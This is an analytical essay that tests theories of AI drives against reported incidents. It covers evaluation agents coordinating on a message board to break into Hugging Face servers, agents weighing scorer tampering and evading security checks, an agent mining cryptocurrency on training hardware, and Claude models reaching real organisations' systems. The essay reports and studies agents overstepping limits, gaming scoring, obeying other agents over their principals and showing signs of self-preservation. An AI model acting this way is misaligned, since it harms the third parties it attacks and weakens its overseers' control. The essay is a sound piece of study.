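The concentration on unsolved tasks fits both explanations. An agent that plans has more reason to cheat when honest work looks hopeless, and the models had learned to probe their surroundings especially when the expected tools were missing or broken. Individual decisions are more informative. One agent had set a trap that would send the others information about the scorer after its own run ended, and it considered tampering with the scoring as well. Like the chess robot deciding whether to resist shutdown, it weighed the likely benefit against the risk. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk of failing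 its task might be above 20%. It then dropped the idea and removed the trap.

Another agent, which had been assigning work to many others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break into. Its helpers found no connection, and the agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. An agent that gathered access purely out of habit would have had no reason to do so.

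But METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find something new in other agents' records and to help the wider group. It might have acted out of habit, or on a reasonable guess that access usually turns out to be useful. Alexander expects training on task success to produce several desires, including desires to finish the present task, to repeat actions that worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. All of these would have led an agent towards Hugging Face, so we can't tell from the break-in alone which was responsible.

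### Goals that passed between agents

The incident supports Omohundro's prediction about resources much better than his prediction about goals. He expects a capable agent to guard its goals against change, but these agents accepted new ones from strangers on a message board. One agent wanted to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had permission.

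Some agents refused to take part. One saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and left. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that adding the missing safeguards, which are the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, can cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Agents without these safeguards are a better test of the AI drives thesis than a finished product, because less is counteracting the drives. But the research model wasn't a neutral test, because its training had already pushed it towards this behaviour.

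### Whether the agents protected themselves

The agents did several things that look like self-protection. They backed up their notes in case their computers reset, tried to predict when the resets would come, and evaded automatic security checks. All of this also helped them work on getting past the scorer. METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people.

The agents were also willing to end their own runs. Some of their experiments on the test could crash the agent running them, so organisers recruited agents that had little budget left or thought they could no longer pass. One recruit still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance, but decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but then decided to go ahead.

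An agent that can't pass its task loses nothing by stopping, but it has no reason to stop if it cares only about its own score. These agents must therefore have given some weight to the others or to what the others asked of them. That weight could be very small. Suppose an agent still has a 2% chance of passing, and stopping would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain three in total. It should agree to stop if it values another agent's pass at more than about 0.7% of its own.

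The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This fits Bostrom's point about copies, since the newcomer could carry on the same work.

None of this shows how the agents would have responded to someone switching them off. Many of them, including the leading organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, and it saw no messages suggesting that the agents expected to stop. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, one considered making a new key to replace an expired one, while others decided to wait or told the group that a password had stopped working. As Nolan points out, OpenAI could still identify the model and control access to it.

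The agents therefore showed no clear sign of self-preservation beyond what the tasks required. This is only weak evidence that they lacked it, because they knew of no shutdown to resist. Alexander leaves open whether such a model would resist being turned off if that would prevent it from getting a good score.

### Cryptocurrency and a phone number

An earlier case involved ROME, an agent that research teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba describe in *Let It Flow* (2025). Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME took processors set aside for its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The developers learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations.

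Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with instrumental convergence, but ROME may not have been mining as a means to another goal. According to Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say*, the violations occurred intermittently over several runs, with no clear pattern in time, and the researchers thought they arose as ROME explored ways to interact with its environment. An agent that tries many commands may sometimes start a mining program without having any use for the coins. To tell whether ROME had a use for them, we would need to know whether mining helped it with its tasks, or whether ROME would have stopped when mining didn't help.

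The purpose is clearer in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a live connection. IST recounts that in one test, Claude needed an account on a website where programmers share software. Signing up required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, which cost money. Claude tried to get the money and failed, then found a free email provider.

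Claude wanted money only because it was useful for a small task, as Omohundro's argument predicts. But like the agent that took exactly 500 credits to cover a shortfall of 500, it wanted only what the task required. Claude had also reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged. In another of the three incidents, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped, whereas a robot that cared only about finishing its task would have carried on.

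### From cases to frequencies

One case is enough to refute the claim that AI agents never take resources outside their tasks. Alexander recalls that some people dismissed the paperclip story on the grounds that language models only imitate human text and have no goals. The Hugging Face agents may not have had goals in any deep sense, but they took resources that nobody had offered them and used them to look for more.

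The number of attackers doesn't show whether most agents would do the same. The 700 attackers ran on only two models and read one another's messages, so they aren't 700 independent cases. Their share also depends on which group we count. More than 90% of the agents already on the message board joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, the attackers were only 3.5% of them, though most of the rest may never have found the message board.

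Anthropic's review started from all the runs it could check, so it gives a better idea of frequency. IST reports that the company checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be higher among runs where Claude was able to reach outside systems, because many of the runs may have offered no way to do so. If only 60 had offered one, the rate among those runs would be 10%.

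AISI deliberately gave agents in its tests an opportunity to misbehave by allowing them to use the internet and disabling some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two of its cybersecurity challenges. This is a much higher rate than Anthropic's, but it comes from only two challenges, and one attempt could include several actions. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents show that the problem isn't confined to a single company or week, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many agents had the chance to misbehave.

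The causes are equally hard to establish after the event. OpenAI calls the break-in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. To find out which of these mattered, researchers could run the same agents on solvable tasks or without the message board. They could also tell an agent that its run was about to end and see whether it used its stolen access to keep running. METR couldn't run these tests on the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from OpenAI's own researchers.
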